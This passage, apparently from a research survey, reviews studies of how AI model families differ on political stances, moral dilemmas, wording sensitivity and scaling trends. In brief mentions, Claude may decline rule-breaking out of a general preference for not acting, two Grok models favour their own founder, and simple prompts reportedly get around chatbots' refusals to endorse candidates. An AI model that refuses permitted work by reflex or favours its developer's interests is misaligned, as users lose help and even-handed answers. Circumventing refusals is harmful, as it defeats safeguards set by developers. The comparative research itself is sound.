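| China is justified in governing Tibet | no | DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemini |
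| Kuril Islands dispute | Japan | DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Who owns Crimea | Ukraine | Mistral |
| "Persian Gulf" is the correct name | yes | Mistral |
| Intervention abroad to protect human rights is justified | yes | Gemini |
| Kashmir dispute | India | o3-mini (unclear) |
| Children should make the main decisions about themselves | no | Grok, Llama |
| Religion should play a role in politics and social life | no | Grok, Mistral |
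| Demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring | yes | Mistral, Llama, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair of models that took the same stance on every issue. The study included four OpenAI models, which allows a rough test of whether models from the same developer agree more often. Pairs of OpenAI models agreed on 95% of issues on average, compared with 80% for pairs from different developers, or 89% if DeepSeek and Mistral are excluded. Models from the same developer therefore seem more alike on these questions, but the study allows this comparison only for OpenAI.

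Some of the lone dissents were firmer than others. Alali and colleagues tried four other ways of asking, such as adding an argument for the other side. Gemini changed its stance on intervention under three of the four. DeepSeek kept its stance on minority rights and the South China Sea under all four, but shifted on Xinjiang under two. Mistral, a small model with seven billion parameters, was the least steady, taking opposite sides on 11 of the 24 issues depending on which of the three original wordings was used.

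### The range of views a model will voice

A model's default position doesn't show which other positions it will argue for. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured the range of positions that 27 models would express and called it an Overton window, a term from political theory for the ideas a society considers acceptable to express. They used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which has an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model wrote a short essay on every proposition, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how much the essay agreed with the proposition. The models then repeated the task in eight extreme roles, such as "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian". The size of a model's window is the share of the compass's area that its positions cover.

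Most models were left-leaning and liberal by default, but their windows ranged from 0.3% of the space for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both defaulted to positions very close to the center, but GPT-4's window covered 45.1% of the space and DeepSeek-V2's only 5.6%. Most models would not write in support of authoritarian or right-wing libertarian positions, even in a role that called for them.

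Windows also varied widely within families, from 14.7% to 67.5% for Google's models and from 23.6% to 62.5% for OpenAI's. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are listed at exactly the same default position, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window was 51.4%. Two such different models are unlikely to match to the decimal, so that position may just be where the test places a model that refuses or stays neutral.

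The width of a model's window depends partly on how well the model follows an instruction to play a role, so a wide window is not necessarily a sign of balanced views. A narrow window could result from refusals, a developer's policy, or a weak model's inability to stay in character.

### Similar biases in writing tasks

The strongest evidence that families are alike on political subjects comes from Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*. They combined 3,916 templates from people's real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, and gave a large sample of the resulting prompts to eight models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI. Another language model classified each response as only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only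 negative, or a refusal.

The prompts didn't ask for an opinion, but each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. It wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion and very positively about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions.

Röttger and colleagues compared pairs of models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both models produce each category of text at the same rate and 1 when their texts never fall into the same category. They averaged the divergence across issues. For models from the same family, the average was below 0.01. The highest average for any pair was 0.02, between Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

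A divergence of 0.02 is small but not negligible. If one model wrote positively about an issue in 58% of its texts and negatively in the rest, and another did the reverse, their divergence would be 0.02 even though their majority stances were opposite. But an average of 0.02 over 212 issues means that stark conflicts were rare. Each issue on which two models' stances never overlapped would add 1/212 to their average, so even the least similar pair could have had only about four such issues.

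The models diverged most on two issues, both about Chinese politics, and Qwen, the only Chinese family in the test, accounted for most of the divergence. Qwen was often neutral about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were clearly negative. It also usually wrote positively about China's political system.

Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to 1 (everyone in favor). On average, the models were about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. But Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while answers from the largest model in each family were firmly against it (about −0.5).

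A later study in Swedish, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), also found little difference between models. The study gave six models writing tasks on 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons.

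*IssueBench* can't show how much families differ overall, because it included no Claude, Gemini or Grok models. Grok was the clear outlier in *PoliticsBench*, and Gemini was the clear outlier in the Washington Post's test.

### Developers and regions

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) also used open-ended writing but emphasized differences between models. The researchers asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East to describe 3,991 political figures. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favorable the writer of its own description was toward the person. The researchers labeled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for equality or for nationalization, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

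Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more favorably than models from other regions did. Russian models were relatively favorable toward people associated with the Soviet Union and nationalization. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more positively than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did.

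Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Gemini was more favorable toward people with progressive social values, and Grok toward people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was more supportive of economic planning, while Alibaba's was more favorable toward people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups.

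These results conflict less with *IssueBench* than they seem to. Buyl and colleagues compared regions after subtracting the overall average for each tag, which removes whatever the models have in common. Suppose models from two regions rate human rights campaigners at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both ratings are clearly favorable, but after subtraction one region appears at +0.02 and the other at −0.02. *IssueBench* compares the whole distributions, so it would record the two as nearly identical. Buyl and colleagues also tested models from more countries. Both studies found differences over China.

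Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from how the models judge texts rather than how they write them. The groupings may also be temporary. Buyl and colleagues found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were ideologically similar to Grok 1.5, but in *PoliticsBench* Grok 4.1 was far from both. Either Grok changed or the two tests measure different things.

Qwen models were again at one end of the range in a more recent study of international conflicts. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave seven models legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries and measured how differently they treated each side. All seven were less even-handed on these than on control pairs. The gap ranged from 0.50 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for the larger of two Qwen3.5 models. The smaller one had the second-largest gap, 1.73.

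A developer's influence can be very direct. A demo by the nonprofit CivAI compares 20 models' answers to questions, including which person they like best among Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives, one of whom is xAI's founder, Elon Musk. In ten runs by a journalist at The Decoder, nearly every model chose Gandhi, but two xAI models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, always chose Musk. Grok 4.1 Fast cited his role in creating it. The older Grok 3 chose Gandhi, so the preference for Musk doesn't hold for the whole Grok family.

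Similar training data could explain why models share a lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3, depending on the dataset. The three models' datasets hardly overlapped, but the documents in them expressed similar stances on eight policy issues, and these stances correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88). A correlation across eight issues is consistent with the data causing the lean, but doesn't prove it.

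Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, instead attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior after its initial training on text. Both explanations could be right if similar training data produce the shared lean and each developer's post-training produces some of the differences.

### The language of the question

Comparing model families in English would reveal little about the answers users get in other languages if a model's political opinions changed with the language. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested for such changes in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* They asked 15 models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, and analyzed only the six whose answers were reasonably consistent across wordings.

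The models' stances did not differ significantly overall between English and the other four languages, though models were somewhat more supportive of environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages. All six models mostly leaned left, but several did so significantly less than Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral. Law and order was the only issue on which some models took left-leaning stances and others right-leaning ones.

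Weeber and colleagues then trained two of the models toward left or right views using only English text. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages, which suggests that a model has one set of political opinions across these languages.

Language mattered much more in Alali and colleagues' study when a dispute was between countries with different languages. On seven such disputes, models reversed their stance in 36.7% of cases when asked in the other side's language. GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. Texts in Greek and Turkish probably describe that dispute very differently, while texts in German and Spanish are less likely to differ so sharply on welfare or taxes. Buyl and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since ratings in English, French and Spanish were strongly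 correlated, while those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian differed more.

### Questionnaires, essays and votes

A questionnaire and a writing task can rank the same models differently, partly because only the writing task allows a balanced answer. In the Washington Post's test, Gemini tied with Grok for the smallest average lean because it presented both sides 93% of the time. If Gemini slightly preferred the left-leaning side on each of those questions and had to pick one, it would choose the left every time and become the most left-leaning of the six models, ahead of GPT-5.5, which took the right-leaning side once. Nothing shows that Gemini has such preferences, but a test that accepts balanced answers can't rule them out.

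The wording of the topic also matters. *IssueBench* uses short phrases such as "the ethics of abortion", which a model can discuss without taking a side, whereas a questionnaire would ask whether abortion should be legal. Two models that write equally neutral essays could give opposite answers to that question. Two models that agree with a statement might also write very different essays about it, one enthusiastic and the other full of caveats.

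The political leaning that models show can depend on the question format. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire, with those of 184 members of parliament. The models leaned left on the questionnaire, but when asked to vote on real Swiss referenda, they were closest to two centrist parties, Die Mitte and the FDP.

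Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change. A model like this would look conservative if it were tested only on progressive proposals, and vice versa.

A model's measured position can also differ between runs of the same questionnaire. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight open models in 14 languages, concluded that a single run of the Political Compass Test does not reliably measure a model's political position.

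The most extreme split was over election candidates. IBTimes UK reported in October 2026 (*Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*) that the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. They agreed in fewer than 10% of races.

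Candidates from the same party tend to have similar platforms, so the models answered nearly the same question hundreds of times. As in the kidney experiments, a slight but steady preference could produce opposite choices almost every time. The two models therefore don't necessarily disagree on more than 90% of political issues.

The models also based their choices on different information. GPT-6.1 Sol searched the web more often about abortion and healthcare, and Grok more often about crime, energy, immigration and taxes. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol often relied on Wikipedia and the Associated Press. Some of the split may therefore come from how each model searches the web, though a model's search terms can also reflect political priorities.

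Convovo queried the models through their developer APIs. When it asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok the same question, both declined to recommend anyone. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said simple prompts could get around these refusals.

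## Whether the differences are stable or produced by the test

A model that looks left-leaning on a questionnaire can look centrist when it votes on referenda, and verdicts on moral dilemmas also change with the format. If rewording a question flips a model's verdict, the gaps between models in most of the comparisons so far may come from the prompt rather than from a moral difference.

Sensitivity to wording doesn't always undermine a comparison. Suppose that, averaged over many wordings, model A permits a harmful act in 60% of cases and model B in 40%. A wording that makes both models 10 points more permissive leaves the gap at 20 points. A wording that lowers A by 15 points and raises B by 15 reverses the gap. For any wording w,

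gap under w = (A's average − B's average) + (A's shift under w − B's shift under w)

Two models' answers to a moral question can differ because their average answers across wordings differ, because they respond differently to the particular wording, or by chance. Only the difference between the averages should carry over to new wordings. A study with one wording measures all three together, so its results can't show whether a difference is lasting or due to phrasing. To separate them, researchers have to give several models the same cases in several wordings, and repeat some questions unchanged to measure chance variation.

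### Retelling the same dispute

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied both the stories and the format of the task. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their 2,939 Reddit stories in 11 ways and collected 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten versions. Three of the rewrites were trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Two changed the point of view, one by removing the forum's jargon from the narrator's account and the other by retelling the story in the third person. The other six added a remark meant to sway the verdict. In a separate test on 100 of the original stories, they changed only the format of the task.

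| Model | Three repeats not all alike | Flipped by trivial edits | Flipped by new point of view | Flipped by explaining first | Flipped by moving instructions to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

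Trivial edits seem to have a small effect on GPT-4.1 and Claude, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the edits had no more effect than the models' own randomness. The figures for repeats and edits aren't directly comparable. The repeats column gives the share of stories on which a model's three answers weren't all the same, whereas a flip is one new answer that differs from the majority of those three. If a model's answers vary between two verdicts, a new answer differs from the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as three answers disagree. Randomness alone should therefore flip at most 2.6% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 4.1% of Claude's, but trivial edits flipped about 7% of both.

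Changing the point of view mattered much more. On 37.9% of the stories, verdicts stayed the same after the trivial edits but flipped when the story was told from a new point of view. Some of these flips may have come from a change in the answer format, because the researchers also replaced the forum's labels and instructions with versions that suited the retelling.

On the original stories, Cohen's kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.32 to 0.62. Qwen agreed least with the others (0.32 to 0.44), perhaps partly because it rarely used the labels for shared blame or no blame. Retelling a story changes a verdict nearly as often as switching models does, so a single verdict on one telling is weak evidence that families differ.

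The rewrites barely changed how often the models agreed. Average agreement rose by 0.6 percentage points overall, and by 1.8 points on stories where at least one model flipped. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that many flips were outlying models joining the majority. The overall amount of disagreement evidently isn't specific to how the original narrators told their stories. But average agreement doesn't measure whether the same two models still disagree about the same story after a rewrite.

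Verdicts were least stable on ambiguous stories. The more a model's answers varied when it judged the original story repeatedly, the more often a rewrite flipped its verdict. This correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek in the paper's main analysis, though its abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. Models also seem to disagree more on ambiguous stories. In an analysis of reasoning models, agreement was 24.6% on the stories where the models most often rechecked their conclusions, compared with 81.7% where they seldom did. Stability figures for a whole collection of stories therefore overstate how stable the contested verdicts are.

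The remarks meant to sway the verdict sometimes had the opposite effect. In one story, the narrator questions his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the stories, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and a remark that others had criticized the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. But overall, the six remarks changed a similar share of each model's verdicts, between 10.0% and 12.1%, so they probably explain little of the difference between families.

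Format changes affected the models less evenly. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent when the researchers repeated a question, but the least consistent when they moved the same instructions to the system prompt. Claude changed only 11% of its verdicts after that move. A comparison of the two models could therefore give different results depending on where the instructions are.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than any rewriting of the story, but their sampling favors that result. They chose the stories for the format test so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally among four categories. Half of those verdicts blamed everyone or no one, and these were much more likely to flip than verdicts that blamed one side. Removing the instructions altogether appeared to change 55% of verdicts, but the model that sorted the resulting free-form answers into categories matched human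 raters only about half the time, so many of these changes could be sorting errors.

### Refusals in the trolley cases

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* shows how a refusal can look like a moral position. In it, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley cases than GPT-4o. They named the trolley problem in their prompt, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test on four OpenAI models and added three wordings. One put "No" before "Yes", another described the case instead of naming it, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model endorsed sacrificing one person to save five, out of 100 answers per wording.

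| Case | Model | Original | "No" first | Case described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Switch | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch | o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch | o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
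| Footbridge | o3-mini (reasoning) | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge | o3 (reasoning) | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

On the switch case, GPT-4o's reluctance was mostly due to the prompt's wording. Under the original wording, it refused in 21% of answers and gave no clear verdict in another 48%. When it did choose, it said yes about as often as no. Himmelreich attributes this to the advisory phrase "Should I", which can trigger safety refusals. But his summary of the wordings implies that the version describing the problem instead of naming it kept the same question, and GPT-4o said yes to that version every time. If so, the phrase can't be the whole explanation. Refusals may occur only when a prompt both names a famous problem and asks for advice.

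The difference on the footbridge case partly remained. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the stranger, whereas o3-mini did so in 71% of answers when the prompt described the case and in 53% when it asked whether pushing was permissible. Under the original wording, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, which hid the difference. The same change in wording that revealed the 71-point gap here had closed an 86-point gap between the two models on the switch case.

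GPT-4o mini's answers are harder to interpret. It endorsed the push in 92% of answers under the permissibility wording and almost never under the other wordings. In the switch case, it still answered "Yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so its perfect scores there may not reflect a judgment about the lever.

A model's answers can also change over time. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 41.5% of answers in the original study and in 30.3% of Himmelreich's first run. Nine days later, with the same model version and prompt, the figure was 14%. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model. If researchers test two companies' models on different days, a change of this size could look like a moral difference between them.

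The gaps between the four models show how large a difference can arise between models that give the same verdict once they answer. They can't show how OpenAI's models differ from its competitors', because all four came from OpenAI.

### A preference for "no"

A model that answers every question can still favor one answer for reasons unrelated to the case, and this is harder to notice than a refusal. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found both an omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing, and a yes-no bias, which in this study was a tendency to answer "no" whatever the question asked.

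404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the yes-no bias with a dilemma in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Rewording questions in this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, but shifted the answers of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model.

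Differences in the strength of this bias can look like moral disagreement. Suppose two models would each endorse an act half the time without the bias, and that the bias lowers endorsement when "yes" means acting and raises it equally when "yes" means not acting. With biases of 9.8 and 33.7 points, the models would differ by about 12 points on one wording of the question, and by the same amount in the opposite direction if the wording were reversed.

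The bias may not affect every family in the same way. In the abstract of a preprint, Cheung and colleagues exempt GPT-4o from the tendency to answer "no", while in the published abstract they attribute it to "most" models. As for its source, Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases but the version without chat training had neither. Developers train their chat models differently, so they could easily produce biases of different strengths without intending any difference in moral outlook.

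In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 of the ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' survey. They rewrote each scenario as a pair. For example, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell them to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

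| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

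These rates can differ widely between models from the same developer. The two Llama models are 38 points apart on answering "no" to both, which is most of the range across all eight models. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both least often, but it answered "yes" to both far more often than any other model, so it was less consistent than the larger Llama and Qwen models.

Lee and colleagues use the term "omission bias" for answering "no" to both versions of a question. But doing nothing is always the "no" answer in their design, so a model that tends to say "no" would get the same score. Either tendency is a problem for studies that ask each question only one way. In the footbridge case, for example, saving the five always requires acting and answering "yes", so a model biased against either will look deontological even if it gives no weight to duties.

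The bias was stronger on contested cases. Lee and colleagues selected their scenarios by having a language model answer each one from the standpoint of five ethical theories, then keeping those where at least two theories consistently favored opposite outcomes. The models answered "no" to both questions on about 30% of these scenarios, compared with 12% of a sample of the rejected ones. This gap may partly reflect having a language model select the scenarios, but it fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that verdicts are least stable on ambiguous stories.

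The labels on the options can also affect models' answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Takemoto's self-driving car experiment used the "Case" labels. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld", which seems too strong for some of them. If each group comes first equally often, a habit of picking the first option makes a preference look weaker but can't reverse it. Suppose a model would spare the younger group in 75% of scenarios, an AMCE of 0.5, but in 40% of scenarios it picks the first option regardless. It then spares the younger group in 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65% of scenarios, and its AMCE falls to 0.3.

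### Whether models rank values at all

Claims that one family puts loyalty above fairness, or honesty above comfort, assume that its models rank values in some consistent order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models for transitivity, a minimum condition for such an order. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than sacrilege, it should judge cruelty worse than sacrilege. If it judges sacrilege worse than cruelty, its choices go in a circle and no ranking can represent them.

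The researchers used one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) judged which violation was worse for each of the 21 pairs of principles. Each model judged six sets of these pairs, ranging from more to less severe violations, with the two violations in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model. The researchers read each model's probability of answering "1" or "2" directly instead of sampling answers. They left out Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities.

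In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's favored option in every pair. GPT-5.2 met this standard in 10 of its 12 sets and DeepSeek in nine. Only eight sets met a stricter standard, which required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair. Six of them came from GPT-5.2.

The 36 sets that fit a ranking are far more than random choices would produce, though Wasson and colleagues emphasize the failures. There are 7! = 5,040 possible rankings and 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs, so coin tosses would fit a ranking only about once in 416 sets. The rankings also depended on the order of presentation, which is a more serious problem. When the researchers swapped the two violations in each pair, the result changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be small, because two neighboring principles trading places counts as a change,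 but others were drastic. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second-least bad in the other.

A habit of choosing the first option could produce both the rankings and their reversals. If the principles always appeared in the same order, this habit would produce a perfect ranking that reflected no moral judgment, and swapping the options would reverse it. A single set of answers that fits a ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model is weighing values.

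Averaging the 12 probabilities for each pair gave every model except Llama 4 a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. Wasson and colleagues regard these rankings as an artifact of averaging, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

"Artifact" is perhaps too harsh a word, since averaging over both orders is a standard way to cancel a habit of choosing the first option. The averages may describe real tendencies that are too weak to decide most individual cases. The agreement between the four companies' models may still come partly from the examples, because human raters judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every set. The researchers also turned reasoning off, and a model that reasons before answering might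 have a more stable ranking.

### Which differences survive

Some differences have held up across several ways of asking. In Alali and colleagues' study, DeepSeek kept its positions on the South China Sea and on minority rights in China in all four alternative formats. Qwen wrote more mildly about Chinese politics across thousands of prompts based on real requests. Grok took conservative positions more often than its competitors in role-play, in short answers and in its choice of election candidates. However, each of these tests used a different version of Grok, and none repeated the same questions in another format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that differences over everyday disputes were about as common after rewording, but they tested only one model per developer.

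Only some differences between model families persist when the language of the prompt changes. Models' stances were much the same in all five European languages that Weeber and colleagues tested. On disputes between countries, stances often depended on the language, so a gap between two families may appear only when the prompt is in one country's language.

Other differences largely disappear when the test or the model version changes. GPT-4o's reluctance to pull the lever depended on the prompt. Preferences between kidney patients with different numbers of children often changed with the order of the questions or the chat history. The choice between passengers and pedestrians isn't a stable family trait either, since Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed its preference after an update. A model's ranking of moral principles is also unreliable if it comes from only one order of presentation.

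Several of the most striking differences lack these checks. Gemini was the only one of Madur's five models to permit the footbridge push, but Madur gave only ten cases a second wording, and Himmelreich's four wordings covered only OpenAI's models. GPT-4o mini's jump from 0% to 92% shows that wording matters a great deal in this case. The values that distinguished each developer's models in Zhang and colleagues' study are also uncertain without a measure of random variation.

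Claude's refusals to break rules on Philosophy Bench could reflect a commitment to duty or a general preference for declining. Paired scenarios like the one about the deer could help distinguish the two. In the benchmark's sales scenario, Claude could learn that a colleague will send the confidential customer data unless Claude steps in. Claude should then intervene if it is committed to protecting the data, but not if it merely prefers not to act.

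## Whether disagreement shrinks in larger and newer models

The five recent models that Madur tested agreed on most scenarios, while the seven older models in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's Reddit study often disagreed. The two studies used very different cases, so this difference may not mean that newer models agree more.

No published study appears to have compared how often model families disagree on ambiguous moral cases at different levels of capability. A direct test would give the same contested cases to weaker and stronger models from several developers and measure disagreement between the families at each level. Researchers have instead measured how far models' moral judgments are from people's as the models grow, or which way those judgments lean. Either trend could increase or reduce disagreement between families.

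### Size, version and reasoning

A "better" model may have more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), be a newer version, or reason for longer before it answers. Developers often change all three at once, so a comparison of GPT-3.5 with o3 can't show which change mattered.

The effect of size is easiest to isolate in open models, because developers often release several sizes together. For example, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. But a developer may also train its small and large models differently, so size may not be the only difference between them.

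The effect of a newer version is harder to isolate than the effect of size, because developers of closed models rarely disclose sizes and a new version may also be larger. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) includes three successive versions of DeepSeek V3, but reports only the effect of release date across all the models it tested. An update can also change a model's preference without reducing disagreement between families, as when Gemini 1.5 Flash switched from favoring passengers to favoring pedestrians.

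Researchers can turn reasoning on and off in the same model. When Madur did so, overall agreement hardly changed.

### A scaling law for the Moral Machine

Takemoto gave the self-driving car dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, counting a model tested both with and without reasoning as two configurations. Most were open models, such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. He also included GPT and Claude models, using published estimates of their size.

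Each configuration judged 10,000 scenarios, or 5,000 if it used reasoning. Takemoto calculated each configuration's AMCE for each of the nine attributes, then measured the distance D between these nine values and the human values. D is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Larger models were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. If S is the number of parameters, the curve that fitted best was

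D ∝ S^(−0.10)

With this exponent, a model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, and halving the distance takes roughly a thousandfold increase in size. Size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of distance (R² = 0.50). A logarithmic curve fits nearly as well (R² = 0.47), but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the logarithmic curve predicts distance itself rather than its logarithm. The downward trend is therefore better established than its exact form.

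Takemoto then checked whether something other than size could explain the trend. His statistical model gave each family its own starting point and slope, and also included release date and reasoning as predictors. The effect of size remained, with an exponent of 0.12 in the fullest version. Release date had no significant effect after accounting for size (p = 0.76), but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend over time would be hard to detect.

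Reasoning made a difference, mainly in small models. The fitted coefficients imply that it brings a model with 10 billion parameters about 20% closer to people, but one with 100 billion only about 9% closer.

The control for model family is limited because Takemoto used only five groups: DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and "Other", which includes GPT, Claude and Mistral. The analysis shows that no single open family produced the trend, but not whether a Claude model and a GPT model of the same size have similar preferences.

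### Why closeness to people isn't agreement

Suppose two models are at distances a and b from the human average. The distance d between the two models depends on the directions in which they depart from it:

d² = a² + b² − 2ab cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two departures. If both models differ from people in the same way, θ is 0° and d is the difference between a and b. If they differ in opposite ways, θ is 180° and d is a + b. Takemoto reports how a and b change with size, but does not report θ.

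His simplest family-adjusted fit puts a typical model with one billion parameters at a distance of 1.39 from people, and one with 1,000 billion parameters at 0.71. Two of the small models could therefore be up to 2.8 apart, and two of the large ones up to 1.4. Although the maximum halves, actual disagreement could still rise with model size. For example, two small models that depart from human choices in directions 30° apart would be 0.72 from each other, while two large ones that depart in directions 90° apart would be 1.0 from each other.

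Random answers also complicate the comparison. A model that chose at random in every scenario would have an AMCE of zero on every attribute. Its distance from people would be about 1.1, judging by the human AMCEs in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, and the fitted line gives the same distance for a model with ten billion parameters. A typical model of that size is thus no closer to people than one that answers at random. Two random models would also have identical AMCEs but give opposite verdicts half the time. As models grow and form definite preferences, differences that noise had hidden may appear.

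Takemoto also noticed that larger models lie closer to the fitted line, so large models of similar size differ from people by similar amounts, though possibly in different directions. He leaves open whether larger models are converging on one moral profile or only becoming more consistent.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used a different test, scoring models' explanations on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It found no sign that larger models were more consistent across six dilemmas (the correlation of −0.46 was not significant). But nearly every model was already very consistent, and a model can keep to one stage of reasoning while its preferences about whom to save change.

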